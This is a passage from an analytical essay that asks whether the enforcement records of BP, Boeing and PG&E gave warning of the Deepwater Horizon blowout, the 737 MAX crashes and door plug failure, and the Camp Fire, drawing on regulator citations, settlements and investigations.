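- **6 August 2003:** a citation for discharging pollutants into the Gulf.
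- **20 March 2007:** a shutdown of some machinery because of improper electrical grounding.

MMS officials then told the Associated Press that the agency had rescinded the 2007 citation after an informal appeal, because the equipment had complied with the rules. That leaves five citations, the last in August 2003. Later reports also counted five, but included the 2007 citation. Strickler's *BP Rig Missed 16 Inspections Before Explosion* dated the last one to February 2007. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* counted three in 2002, one in 2003 and one in 2007, and cited letters showing that BP had challenged the last without success. The agency may have rejected one appeal and granted another, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The 2007 citation concerned a pressure washer, so it has little bearing on whether the record warned of a blowout.

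The 2002 citations are more relevant because three of the four concerned well control drills or the blowout preventer, which matter greatly when a well starts to flow. But the citations were almost eight years old by April 2010, and Transocean had modified the blowout preventer in 2005. The agency never put the Deepwater Horizon on its informal watch list for problem rigs, and in 2009 it presented the rig as a safety model for the industry.

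The years without citations are weaker evidence than they seem, because inspectors visited less often. MMS policy was to inspect each working rig at least once a month. The agency's own figures show 40 inspections in the Deepwater Horizon's first 40 months in the Gulf, but only 48 in the 64 months from January 2005, which is 16 fewer than were due, or a quarter of the total. The agency had at first reported far fewer visits. Officials said inspectors could miss a rig because of bad weather or because it was moving between jobs. Moving can explain only part of the gap, since by one industry firm's count the rig had been at work on about 93 percent of days since starting its first well in the Gulf.

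Inspectors spent two hours or less on the rig on each of their last three visits, between February and April 2010. A trainee made the final visit alone on 1 April. He later told investigators that he had been in training for four months and had inspected drilling operations only during that training. The agency had 55 inspectors in the Gulf for 90 drilling rigs and about 3,500 production platforms.

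The inspection reports described the blowout preventer as working properly and mentioned no "kicks" (surges of gas into the well) after October 2008. But workers told Robert Bea, an engineering professor at the University of California, Berkeley, that the rig had struggled with repeated kicks in the weeks before it sank. If the workers were right, the inspectors either did not learn of these kicks or did not record them.

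Better inspectors still might not have cited the rig for the decisions that led to the blowout. The Oil Spill Commission found that federal regulations had no meaningful requirements for cementing a well or testing the cement, and did not cover the negative-pressure test, which checks whether oil and gas can leak into a well once the crew reduces the pressure holding them back. Halliburton's cement for Macondo had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but no rule covered this danger. Regulation of the oil lines at Prudhoe Bay seems to have had a similar gap, since EPA's *BP North Slope Clean Water Act Settlement* (2011) indicates that federal pipeline integrity rules did not apply to them until the settlement.

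Just after the disaster, the government checked the rest of the deepwater fleet. Inspectors visited 29 rigs between 27 April and 4 May 2010, with instructions to concentrate on blowout preventers and well control drills. The Minerals Management Service's *MMS Deepwater Drilling Rig Inspection Report* (2010) lists only four citations, on two rigs, both owned by Transocean. The crew of one, the Development Driller II, had run its last two pressure tests of the blowout preventer from the same control station, although the rules required it to alternate between two. That rig was working for BP according to the report's text, but the report's table lists the operator as BHP, another oil company. The other three citations went to a rig working for Shell, for flammable material in a scrap bin, a hole in a floor grating and expired eye wash bottles.

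Inspectors found no violations on 27 of the 29 rigs, even though they had just seen what could go wrong on the Deepwater Horizon. Those rigs may have been sound, but the Deepwater Horizon had also passed its last inspection without a citation, 19 days before it exploded.

BP's record in its other Gulf operations was more mixed. A retired MMS official recalls on his blog, Bud's Offshore Energy, that inspectors found no violations on BP's production platforms in 2008. The agency named BP a finalist for its national safety award in 2009. He adds that BP's drilling record was weaker than its production record and inspectors had raised concerns about it, which is why the 2009 award went to Devon Energy. He understood that BP was the leading candidate for the 2010 award, but the agency cancelled the ceremony after the blowout.

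If he remembers correctly, the regulator had noticed a weakness in BP's drilling, the part of its business later involved in the disaster, but he notes that the published data still don't separate drilling violations from production ones. He was also writing after the disaster, when old concerns about BP's drilling would have been easier to remember. The Oil Spill Commission did not distinguish between drilling and production, and called BP's recent safety record in offshore drilling "reportedly excellent".

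Some earlier fines involved hazards more like those in the eventual accident. Beyerstein, in *Exploding Rig's Operator Has History of Safety Violations*, searched the agency's penalties over the previous decade against BP Exploration and Production, the company's Gulf subsidiary. After losing control of a well, the subsidiary had paid $41,000 for not checking that employees were trained for their well control duties. It had also paid $190,000 for a wrongly installed diverter, equipment that steers escaping gas away from a rig, which inspectors discovered after a fire. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew likewise failed to divert mud and gas away from the rig in the first minutes of the blowout. The two fines together came to less than 0.3 percent of what OSHA proposed at Texas City in 2009. A reader would have noticed them by sorting BP's record by hazard, but probably not by sorting it by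 the size of the fines.

It is harder to say whether BP lost control of wells unusually often. The Oil Spill Commission lists 79 such accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009. Five are listed under BP's name, which is spelled four ways, and four of the five date from 2001 or 2002. Apache, another operator, also had five. The list does not give the number of wells each company drilled, so it cannot show which had the higher rate.

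### From one division to another

The three accidents had a parent company in common but differed in most other ways.

| | Texas City, 2005 | Prudhoe Bay, 2006 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP subsidiary | BP Products North America | BP Exploration (Alaska) | BP Exploration and Production |
| Main safety regulator | OSHA | PHMSA | Minerals Management Service |
| Hazard | Overfilled tower at an old refinery | Corrosion in an old pipeline | Oil and gas under pressure in a new well |
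| Main contractors involved | None in operating the tower | None in operating the pipeline | Transocean (rig and crew), Halliburton (cement) |

Three years before the blowout, the chair of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board argued publicly that BP's accidents had a common cause. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt*, Merritt (2007) compared the Texas City explosion with the Prudhoe Bay leaks for a committee of the House of Representatives. Her agency had just finished investigating Texas City, and she had read a report on the Alaska pipelines that BP had commissioned from the consultants Booz Allen Hamilton. She found "striking similarities" between the two. Budgets at both sites followed targets from above rather than an assessment of risk. Managers in Alaska had not revised their corrosion strategy, although a 2004 audit had called for a revision, and staff at Texas City had completed only 33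 percent of the actions recommended after process safety incidents. Both sites changed managers often and judged safety mainly by injury rates.

Snow (2007), in *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery*, reported that witnesses and lawmakers at a House hearing agreed that cost-cutting had weakened safety at both BP's Alaska pipeline and its Texas refinery. By 2007, then, there was already a serious public argument that the problem came from the parent company.

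The comparison has limits as evidence. Merritt told the committee that her agency had not investigated Prudhoe Bay and that she had taken the consultants' findings at face value. Both sites had also been chosen because they had accidents, so she could not tell whether tight budgets, unfinished audits and frequent changes of manager were less common at BP's other sites or at other oil companies.

One piece of her evidence partly avoids this problem. In 2004 BP audited 35 of its business units and found common weaknesses, including overdue maintenance and managers giving too little attention to completing the actions that safety reviews had recommended. Not all of these units were accident sites, so the audit is better evidence of a company-wide failing than another comparison of two disasters would be. However, it did not compare BP with a rival company.

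Insurance Journal's *BP Wins Ruling Keeping Prior Accidents Out of Gulf Spill Trial* (2012) reported that Judge Carl Barbier blocked evidence about BP's earlier accidents at Texas City and Prudhoe Bay because they were "not sufficiently similar" to the Deepwater Horizon blowout. Courthouse News reported that the disputed exhibits also covered accidents in 2000 at BP's petrochemical complex in Grangemouth, Scotland. The ruling is a reason to doubt that BP's record pointed plainly to Macondo. But a judge deciding what evidence can be used to establish fault needs a closer match between accidents than a regulator deciding where to send inspectors. Poor follow-up of safety audits in Alaska could be a good reason to examine BP's wells, even if it would prove nothing about who was to blame for a particular blowout.

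The official inquiries supported two explanations of the disaster. The first is that the failing was specific to BP. The Oil Spill Commission called BP's safety lapses "chronic" and concluded that the company lacked consistent, reliable ways to manage risk. It found the same emphasis on personal safety over process safety at Grangemouth, Forties Alpha, Texas City and Prudhoe Bay. A separate federal investigation also put most of the blame for the blowout on BP, according to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon Joint Investigation Team Concludes BP, Transocean and Halliburton Violated Safety* (2011). If this explanation is right, BP's bad record in Alaska and Texas should have raised outsiders' estimates of the danger at its wells relative to those of other operators.

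The second explanation is that the whole offshore industry was at fault. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the commission said that the mistakes of BP, Halliburton and Transocean "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". Other companies also faced cost and schedule pressure. EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* (2011) reports that investigators found all three companies paid employees according to how fast they completed a well, not how safely. The commission also noted that offshore workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European ones between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies worked in both. This suggests that differences in regulation and working practice contributed to the gap. If the industry as a whole was unsafe, BP's convictions on land do little to explain why its well blew out before anyone else's.

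Both explanations can be partly true, and the evidence does not show how much weight each deserves. Cost pressure and weak follow-up could have made BP more dangerous than its competitors even if all of them were taking too much risk. BP's record up to April 2010 justified a close look at how it managed process safety in the Gulf, especially after OSHA's 2009 findings, but not a prediction that one of its wells was about to blow out. By the retired MMS official's count, companies had drilled 25,000 wells in American federal waters over the previous 25 years without a death from loss of well control. Even if BP's record had meant several times the normal risk, the chance of a fatal blowout at any one well would have been very small.

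The closest warning of the Macondo blowout may have been an accident at another company. In August 2009, eight months before Macondo, a well at the Montara field off Australia blew out and leaked tens of thousands of barrels of oil over two and a half months. A cement seal had failed. Halliburton, which also worked on the Macondo well, had done the cementing, but the Australian inquiry declined to criticise it because the well's operator controlled the work. The hazard at Montara was more like Macondo's than the hazards at Texas City or Prudhoe Bay were, but a search of BP's enforcement record would not have found the accident.

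## The FAA's 2015 settlement with Boeing

BP's enforcement record consisted mainly of penalties for past breaches. In December 2015 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, reached a settlement with Boeing that also set conditions for the future. Boeing paid $12 million immediately and accepted a deferred penalty of up to $24 million, due only if it missed its commitments over the next five years. A missed commitment could therefore provide a new, dated warning sign before anyone was hurt.

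Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed within those five years, one flown by Lion Air on 29 October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. The FAA did not charge Boeing any of the deferred penalty until February 2021.

### Delegated certification

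An American manufacturer needs the FAA's approval for the design of an airliner and for the system that produces it. The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so the law allows it to delegate some of the work, and it has done so for more than 50 years. Under the current scheme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a company sets up a unit of its own employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX explains that the FAA meant to delegate the review of familiar, low-risk designs and stay directly involved in new or safety-critical ones.

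Members of the unit work for Boeing but are supposed to judge its aircraft as the FAA would. Laris reported in *Boeing has a long history of failing to fix safety problems* that senior Boeing employees who were meant to represent the FAA sometimes argued for the company instead, even travelling to Washington to do so. In the 2015 settlement, Boeing promised that the unit's head and deputy would not argue for the company on specific compliance questions.

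Delegation also affects what can enter an enforcement record, because the FAA gets much of its information about a new design from the company's staff. The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which Boeing's delegated staff did not pass on important safety information about the 737 MAX, since no rule required them to. Such omissions are not violations, and the FAA may never learn of them.

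### The thirteen cases

The FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015) closed 13 enforcement investigations, but the FAA described only two of them when it announced the deal.

One concerned fuel tanks. In 1996 a tank exploded on TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, killing all 230 people aboard. In 2008 the FAA required manufacturers to provide instructions for fitting equipment that fills fuel tanks with nitrogen, which does not burn. According to the Associated Press article *FAA fines Boeing $12M for fuel tank, other violations*, the deadline was 27 December 2010, and Boeing delivered its 747 instructions on 24 October 2011, 301 days late. Chew (2015), in *Boeing Was Just Hit With a $12 Million Fine*, adds that the 757 instructions were 406 days late and that the two delays affected 383 American aircraft.

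In the other case, Boeing discovered in September 2008 that it had been installing misshapen fasteners from a supplier in its 777s. The FAA alleged that the company repeatedly submitted plans with deadlines for fixing the problem and then failed to carry them out. It finally did so in November 2010.

The FAA originally proposed fines of $13.57 million over the fuel tanks and $2.7 million over the fasteners. The $12 million settlement of all 13 cases was less than the proposed fine for the fuel tanks alone. According to AVweb's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement*, the FAA said it did not allege unsafe conditions, and Boeing said most of the cases dated back years. An outsider reading the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Boeing was slow with its paperwork.

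The agreement itself was more worrying because the FAA had identified most of the cases as "apparent failures of corrective action". Boeing had either not made a promised correction or made one that did not last, which suggested that the causes of the breaches remained.

Twenty months before the first crash, *Falsified papers, sloppy work led FAA to fine Boeing in 2015* (Gates, 2017) described the other investigations, using documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. A mechanic at a supplier had admitted entering false inspection data on 777 cargo doors for seven or eight years. At a Boeing plant, a mechanic and an inspector had signed off a 787 fuel leak repair that nobody had done, and the aircraft later leaked fuel in airline service. The FAA also found loose nuts without locking wire, tools left inside aircraft, and parts that workers had removed and reinstalled without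 documentation.

Boeing told Gates that none of these matters posed an immediate risk to flight safety, that the 787 leak was an isolated event, and that all the doors from that supplier had met specifications when rechecked. But an FAA audit in 2000 had found "systemic" failures in Boeing's quality control. The company added hundreds of inspectors after that audit, yet some of the same problems had returned 15 years later.

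### How the settlement could have given warning

The agreement took effect on 1 January 2016. It covered 12 areas, including internal audits and supplier checks, and set numerical targets for some of them. A rising percentage of Boeing's certification plans had to be of "first-pass quality", meaning that they had no material deficiencies and the FAA could accept them on first submission. The agreement also set percentages for meeting deadlines. After the first year, Boeing was to have no repeat findings of improper "stamping", in which an employee wrongly marks a job as complete. Boeing also had to introduce a safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and reducing risks before they cause an accident.

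Each year from 2017 to 2020, Boeing had to report by 15 January on its performance in the previous calendar year. The FAA then had eight weeks to tell the company whether it was satisfied. If the FAA was not satisfied, Boeing had 20 business days to respond and could ask for a chance to correct the shortfall. The FAA could accept Boeing's plan and check the results later, or it could charge part of the deferred penalty. Boeing had no right to appeal such a charge. The FAA could charge at most $12 million for failures up to 30 June 2018 and at most another $12 million for later ones.

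| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2017 | First annual report due, with the FAA's response due by 12 March |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the 737 MAX |
| 15 January 2018 | Second annual report due, with the FAA's response due by 12 March |
| 30 June 2018 | End of the first penalty period |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air crash |
| 15 January 2019 | Third annual report due, with the FAA's response due by 12 March |
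| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash |
| June 2019 | Laris reports that Boeing has missed some obligations |
| 31 December 2020 | The agreement expires |
| 25 February 2021 | The FAA announces $5.4 million in deferred penalties |

Two full rounds of reporting should have ended before the Lion Air crash. The first would have come too late to affect the original approval of the 737 MAX, because the FAA's first response was due in the same month that it certified the aircraft. A bad result in March 2018 could still have prompted another review of the aircraft, which was already in service.

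The yearly reports went to the FAA and to the head of Boeing's airliner business, not to the public. The target percentages are blacked out in the copy of the agreement that the FAA released, so an outsider who obtained Boeing's results could not have compared them with the targets. Boeing maintained that the agreement contained trade secrets and should be exempt from disclosure.

Other clauses made new entries in Boeing's public record less likely. If a missed commitment also breached the regulations, the FAA could penalise it as one or the other, but not both. For the first two and a half years, Boeing could also choose a process under which the FAA would not fine it for certain false stamping by individual employees. Boeing needed time to find the causes, and the process excluded the gravest cases, such as false stamping under pressure from a manager. Even so, the process makes a lack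 of new fines between January 2016 and June 2018 weak evidence that Boeing had improved.

### What became of the missed targets

The FAA apparently had concerns about Boeing's performance before it told the public. Citing two anonymous sources, Laris reported in June 2019 that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations in the first three and a half years of the settlement. In 2018 the FAA chose not to use provisions that could have cost the company $12 million. Laris did not report whether it did so before or after the Lion Air crash. His article appears to be the first public account of the missed obligations, and it came three months after the second crash.

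FAA officials told Laris they had disagreed with Boeing over whether it was using its own problem-solving method to find underlying causes, as it had promised. A person familiar with the settlement described "some resistance" to handing over documents. But Boeing had also made real improvements, including clearer specifications for mechanics, and its audits of a sample of suppliers suggested that accepting incomplete work was not typical. The FAA may have thought it better to keep working with Boeing than to fine it. The agency said it raised concerns with the company as they arose.

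In February 2021 the FAA (2021) charged Boeing $5.4 million, less than a quarter of the maximum, because the company had missed improvement targets and some managers had not given enough priority to complying with the rules. According to The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million for not fulfilling terms*, FAA lawyer Mark Bury wrote to Boeing that it had not met its obligations under half of the 10 terms still pending, and that in some cases its performance had "regressed" despite its plans to correct the problem. Bury's letter did not detail the shortfalls, so even in 2021 an outsider could not tell which ones dated from before October 2018.

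An earlier announcement might have been useful. If the FAA had disclosed in the spring of 2018 that Boeing had missed a target, airlines and foreign regulators would have known that the company was again failing to make fixes it had promised. They would have had a reason to check its work more closely, though the announcement would not have pointed them to MCAS.

### How well the settlement matched the crashes

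Whether the settlement concerned the 737 MAX depends on how broadly one reads it. FlightGlobal reported that it did not involve the MAX, which entered airline service in 2017. But the agreement lists the 737 among the models involved in the 13 cases, and its commitments applied to Boeing's whole airliner business while the company was finishing the MAX's design.

Most of the 13 cases concerned factory work and late submissions, whereas the crashes came from a design flaw. Loose nuts on a 787 could not have revealed that MCAS relied on one sensor. A Boeing engineer had questioned the use of a single sensor on 17 December 2015, five days before the FAA announced the settlement, but in an internal email that no outsider would have seen.

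The 2015 agreement relates more closely to the 737 MAX's problems with delegation and disclosure. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of the work on the plane and that Boeing's delegated staff could not act independently of the company. The Justice Department found that two Boeing employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The agreement dealt with related problems by barring the leaders of Boeing's delegated unit from arguing the company's case and requiring better, more timely submissions. According to Laris, Boeing later took more than a year to tell the FAA about a software fault that had disabled a cockpit warning light on the 737 MAX.

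Still, the agreement's targets were poorly suited to detecting concealment, even if they could expose carelessness. A certification plan counted as first-pass quality if the FAA could accept it without material deficiencies. If the plan omitted a danger the FAA did not know about, the agency might accept it, and Boeing's score would go up.

The committee examined only Boeing's unit, so it is also unclear how much Boeing's use of delegation differed from that of other manufacturers. In a survey of FAA staff, described in a contractor's draft report from February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in aircraft certification said the agency did not delegate appropriately. If delegation was weak throughout the industry, the weaknesses in Boeing's unit were less of a sign that Boeing was especially dangerous.

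A finding from an accident investigation resembled the 737 MAX failures more closely. In 2013 regulators grounded the 787 worldwide after two of its batteries caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in November 2014 that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had failed to notice the omission. With MCAS, Boeing again underestimated how a failure could unfold, and the FAA again approved the design. The finding had been public for nearly four years when the Lion Air aircraft crashed, but a search limited to enforcement actions would have missed it.

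### Pressure on delegated staff

On the day it announced the $5.4 million penalty, the FAA also announced that it had settled two cases about interference with Boeing employees who did work delegated by the agency. Boeing paid $1,217,854. The FAA had alleged that Boeing gave these employees' unit an improper structure and that Boeing managers put undue pressure on its members, including over the inspection of a 787. It had also alleged that managers retaliated against a manager in the unit for reporting pressure, but it dropped that claim after reviewing the evidence further, according to its agreement with Boeing.

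The agreement gives no dates for the conduct. Laris reported that the FAA investigated a complaint from a delegated inspector at Boeing's South Carolina plant in April 2019, and told Boeing in June that managers had interfered. The inspector had been answering to more than one boss. The South Carolina case appears to be the larger of the two. The FAA proposed penalties in both cases in August 2020, so neither could have served as a public warning of the crashes.

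Boeing had evidence of the problem much earlier. In an internal survey in November 2016, 11 months into the settlement and four months before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, 39 percent of its delegated staff said they had experienced undue pressure. The survey became public only through a congressional hearing in October 2019. That figure would have been a more direct warning about delegated certification than any of the 13 cases.

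### The second record and the door plug

The crashes led to a new set of penalties, all of them public well before Boeing's next major accident.

| Date | Action | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Deferred prosecution agreement costing $2.5 billion, including a $244 million fine | Two employees misled the FAA about MCAS |
| February 2021 | $5.4 million in deferred penalties | Missed targets under the 2015 settlement |
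| February 2021 | $1.2 million settlement | Pressure on delegated staff |
| May 2021 | $17 million settlement, with up to $10.2 million more deferred | Unapproved or possibly faulty parts on 737s |

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain terms for a set period. It is much like a deferred penalty, except that the company risks a conviction as well as money. The Associated Press' *Boeing will pay $6.6 million to settle FAA allegations* (2021) notes that Boeing admitted the two employees' deception.

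The May 2021 settlement concerned the 737 factory. The FAA said in *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021) that Boeing had fitted 759 aircraft with equipment containing unapproved sensors. It had also presented about 178 aircraft for approval that might have had nonconforming slat tracks, the rails that guide movable panels on the front of the wing. The Associated Press reported that Boeing built the aircraft between 2015 and 2019. Much of the conduct therefore took place while the company was supposed to be improving under the 2015 settlement. The size of the fine is a poor guide to how serious the violations were, because federal law limited the FAA to about $30,000 for each defective aircraft delivered, according to AviationPros' *Boeing will Pay FAA at Least $17 Million Over 737 Production Mistakes* (2021).

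This time the commitments were easier to follow. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) gave Boeing 60 to 120 days to complete most of the listed actions, including an assessment of whether it was ready to build 737s faster. It also required the FAA to issue any findings of noncompliance by early January 2022, or within 90 days of the last deadline if that was later. It is unclear whether the FAA charged any of the deferred $10.2 million. The agreement was designed to end long before the January 2024 accident, so it could not have produced new warning signs in the months leading up to it.

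On 5 January 2024 a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737-9, a version of the 737 MAX, at about 14,800 feet as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The plug was a panel filling an exit opening that the airline did not need. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug during production for nearby repairs and then closed it without the bolts that held it in place. They had not made the required removal record, and nobody did a quality inspection of the closed plug. Manufacturing Dive reported that none of the technicians who specialised in the job was at work at the time.

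The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight for the accident. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* also names the FAA's ineffective enforcement and audit planning as a contributing cause, because the agency had not made Boeing address "repetitive and systemic" problems with parts removal.

The four actions of 2021 gave only a general warning of this. The deferred prosecution agreement involved by far the largest sum, but it concerned deception about software. The May settlement concerned the relevant aircraft and involved parts that did not match the approved design. But it dealt mainly with sensors and parts from suppliers, not with work that Boeing's employees undid and failed to record.

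The older record was closer to the door plug case. One finding that Gates published in 2017 was that workers had removed parts and assemblies, reworked them and reinstalled them without documentation or authorisation from quality staff, much as happened with the door plug. The same article also covered fuel leaks, tight wiring, overheated composites and lost tools, so a reader in 2017 had no reason to single out removal records. But the resemblance reflects a fault that lasted. According to the NTSB's *DCA24MA063 Board Meeting Summary* (2025), Boeing's process for removing parts had been troubled for at least 10 years, and corrective actions that the FAA had accepted did not work.

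Boeing started its safety management system in 2016 under the settlement, but the NTSB found that the company had not fully put it into practice. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* calls the system inadequate during the two years before the door plug accident, when it was voluntary and had no formal FAA oversight. The missed targets of 2016 to 2020 may therefore have been a better warning of the door plug failure than of the crashes, although the FAA never identified them publicly.

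The FAA had far more information than any outsider but did not see the pattern. The NTSB found that the agency's surveillance, audit planning and record systems were inadequate to identify repeated and systemic faults in how Boeing removed parts. The NTSB's chair said that the deficiencies should have been evident, according to Michigan Public (2025). The FAA had years of its own findings about that process to compare, although the deficiencies were certainly easier to see once investigators knew which process had failed.

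After the accident, the FAA increased its oversight of the Renton factory and temporarily capped 737 production at 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed a further $3.1 million in fines for conduct between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule. If that is true, the interference that the FAA penalised in 2021 happened again within three years.

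The criminal case had less effect than the size of the original settlement suggested. AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement* reported that by mid-2024 the Justice Department was investigating Boeing in relation to the deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached it, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department then made a new agreement with Boeing and asked the judge to dismiss the charge, which he did in November 2025. A search for convictions would therefore miss this case, even though Boeing had admitted the deception.

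## Pacific Gas and Electric's penalties and convictions before the Camp Fire

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which supplies gas and electricity in northern and central California, already had six felony convictions when one of its power lines started the Camp Fire on 8 November 2018. It was 21 months into five years of federal probation, and an outside monitor was checking its safety work.

The fire began under a tower on the Caribou-Palermo line, a high-voltage transmission line in Butte County. According to KQED (2019), a C-hook connector snapped on the nearly century-old tower, and a live cable swung against the steel, producing an electric arc. The Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020) records that PG&E's control centre logged an interruption on the line at 6:15 a.m. and that the fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than 90 minutes.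 It destroyed about 18,800 buildings. The state's utility regulator counts 85 deaths, while the district attorney attributes 84 directly to the fire.

PG&E's largest penalties before the Camp Fire were for violations in its gas operations. The penalties for its electrical operations were much smaller, and most of that amount was for a violation involving a single tree.

### The gas record

In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. In April 2015 the regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), penalised the company $1.6 billion. Electricity Forum's *CPUC penalizes PG&E $1.6 billion for pipeline violations* breaks this down into $850 million for pipeline improvements, $400 million in credits on customers' bills, about $50 million for other safety measures, and a $300 million fine paid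 to the state, which was less than a fifth of the total.

A federal jury convicted PG&E in August 2016 of obstructing the accident investigation and of five of the 11 pipeline safety charges. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the offences included failing to gather the information needed to evaluate threats to its pipelines and deliberately not classifying one line as high risk. PG&E points out in its *Response to Question 50*, a disclosure of its criminal record, that the jury acquitted it on six record-keeping charges and that all the conduct took place before September 2011. The company did not appeal. In January 2017 the court fined it $3 million, less than 0.2 percent of the state penalty, and imposed the probation and the monitor.

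In November 2018 an outsider had some reason to discount PG&E's earlier penalties and convictions. The conduct behind them was at least seven years old, and the CPUC had ordered a large programme of repairs. The Department of the Interior had considered barring PG&E from federal contracts but signed an interim agreement in December 2016 that let it remain eligible.

The convictions were a warning sign of a wildfire only if the failings in PG&E's gas business extended to its power lines. BP's record in Alaska and Texas presents the same difficulty, but the link was closer at PG&E because the convicted company itself ran both networks. The offences also resembled what went wrong on the Caribou-Palermo line. PG&E had not gathered enough information about threats to its pipelines, and it had not inspected an old tower closely enough to see that a hook was wearing through. This resemblance was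 much harder to see before anyone knew about the hook.

### The electric record

PG&E had older convictions involving its power lines. In 1994 the Trauner fire burned about 500 acres and destroyed 12 buildings in Nevada County, California. Elk Grove News' *People v. PG&E* (2018) reports that the county won convictions against PG&E on 739 misdemeanour charges. The 1997 convictions were for letting trees grow too close to its lines. A search limited to felonies, or to the 20 years before the Camp Fire, would have missed them.

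PG&E received few electric citations before 2015, partly because CPUC staff could not fine electric companies directly. They gained that power in December 2014, when the commission created a citation programme for electric companies, according to CPUC's *Electric Safety Citations*. Before that, a fine required a formal case before the commissioners. PG&E's record of electric citations was therefore short in 2018 partly for a reason unrelated to safety.

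The CPUC's list shows five citations against PG&E under the programme before the Camp Fire.

| Incident | Date of citation | Fine | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Jose, November 2014 | July 2015 | $450,000 | Not described in the list |
| Metcalf substation, August 2014 | August 2015 | $50,000 | Not described in the list |
| Butte fire, September 2015 | April 2017 | $8 million | Poor maintenance, involving a tree |
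| Butte fire, September 2015 | April 2017 | $300,000 | Clearance between trees and lines, and reporting of the fire |
| Moss Landing tower, October 2015 | June 2017 | $400,000 | A newly built tower that collapsed |

The five fines total $9.2 million, and 90 percent of that was for the Butte fire. According to Insurance Journal (2017), state investigators found that PG&E and its contractors had failed to maintain a gray pine, which slumped into a power line. The fire killed two people and destroyed more than 900 buildings. This was a serious warning about tree maintenance, but a broken piece of metal started the Camp Fire.

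Only the Moss Landing citation concerned a transmission tower, and that tower was new. Rinker (2017), in *PG&E fined for faulty Monterey County tower*, reported that it fell a week after entering service and cut power to more than 55,000 residents. PG&E had built its concrete footings at the wrong angle. The Camp Fire began when an old hook failed, so preventing one of these failures would not have prevented the other.

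CPUC staff also audited PG&E's maintenance, but their findings do not appear in the list of fines. In April 2016, auditors visited the company's Moss Landing headquarters, reviewed records of inspections, work orders and training, and reported violations of the state's rule on inspecting transmission lines. These findings are probably the part of PG&E's regulatory record most closely related to the cause of the Camp Fire, but they concerned paperwork in a different part of the state.

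None of the five citations concerned ageing transmission hardware. A relevant one came in November 2021, three years after the Camp Fire, when the CPUC fined PG&E $5 million for inadequate inspections of the Ignacio-Alto-Sausalito transmission lines, north of San Francisco. KTVU's *California fines PG&E $7.5M for safety code violations* (2021) dates the poor inspections from 2009 to 2018 and adds that the company finished 22 high-priority repairs late. Most of this conduct took place before the Camp Fire, so an earlier citation could have alerted outsiders to how PG&E inspected its old towers.

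Outsiders did have strong evidence of another kind, from the wildfires of October 2017. Those fires killed 44 people in northern California, 22 of them in fires that the CPUC attributes to PG&E's equipment. By mid-2018 the state fire department, Cal Fire, had found PG&E's equipment responsible for 16 of the 2017 fires, a count that Claims Journal later repeated. But CPUC staff did not publish their report on the fires until June 2019, so on 7 November 2018, the day before the Camp Fire, PG&E had no penalty for them on its record.

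A quicker investigation of the 2017 fires would have made PG&E's record before the Camp Fire look far worse, but the record would still have covered mostly the same kinds of problems. CPUC's *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications* lists 33 violations that staff found in the 2017 fires. They mostly concern dangerous trees, branches too close to wires, missing records, late work and discarded evidence, and none concerns worn hardware on a transmission tower.

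The details suggest a more general weakness in inspection. According to PG&E's settlement agreement with CPUC staff, the company's tree inspectors had marked only one of the trees behind the alleged tree violations for trimming or removal in the previous five years. Its repeated inspections had therefore missed most of the trees that staff later considered hazardous. Anyone who saw the 2017 fires as a failure of inspection as well as tree trimming would have had reason to ask how well the company inspected its towers.

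### Penalties after the fire

Many summaries of PG&E's record include actions that came after the Camp Fire. In December 2018, the CPUC accused PG&E of falsifying records on its gas network. The company had too few staff to find and mark its pipelines before other people dug near them, and under pressure from managers, workers falsified data from 2012 to 2017. According to Claims Journal, the commission said the falsification was common knowledge among supervisors. PG&E acknowledged that it had not met its commitment to accurate records, and said it had since hired more people and improved its tracking system.

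The falsification in this case began less than two years after the San Bruno explosion and continued through the trial and into the first year of probation. It would have undermined the most reassuring interpretation of the gas convictions, that the misconduct had ended by 2011, but the commission did not announce its findings until about five weeks after the fire.

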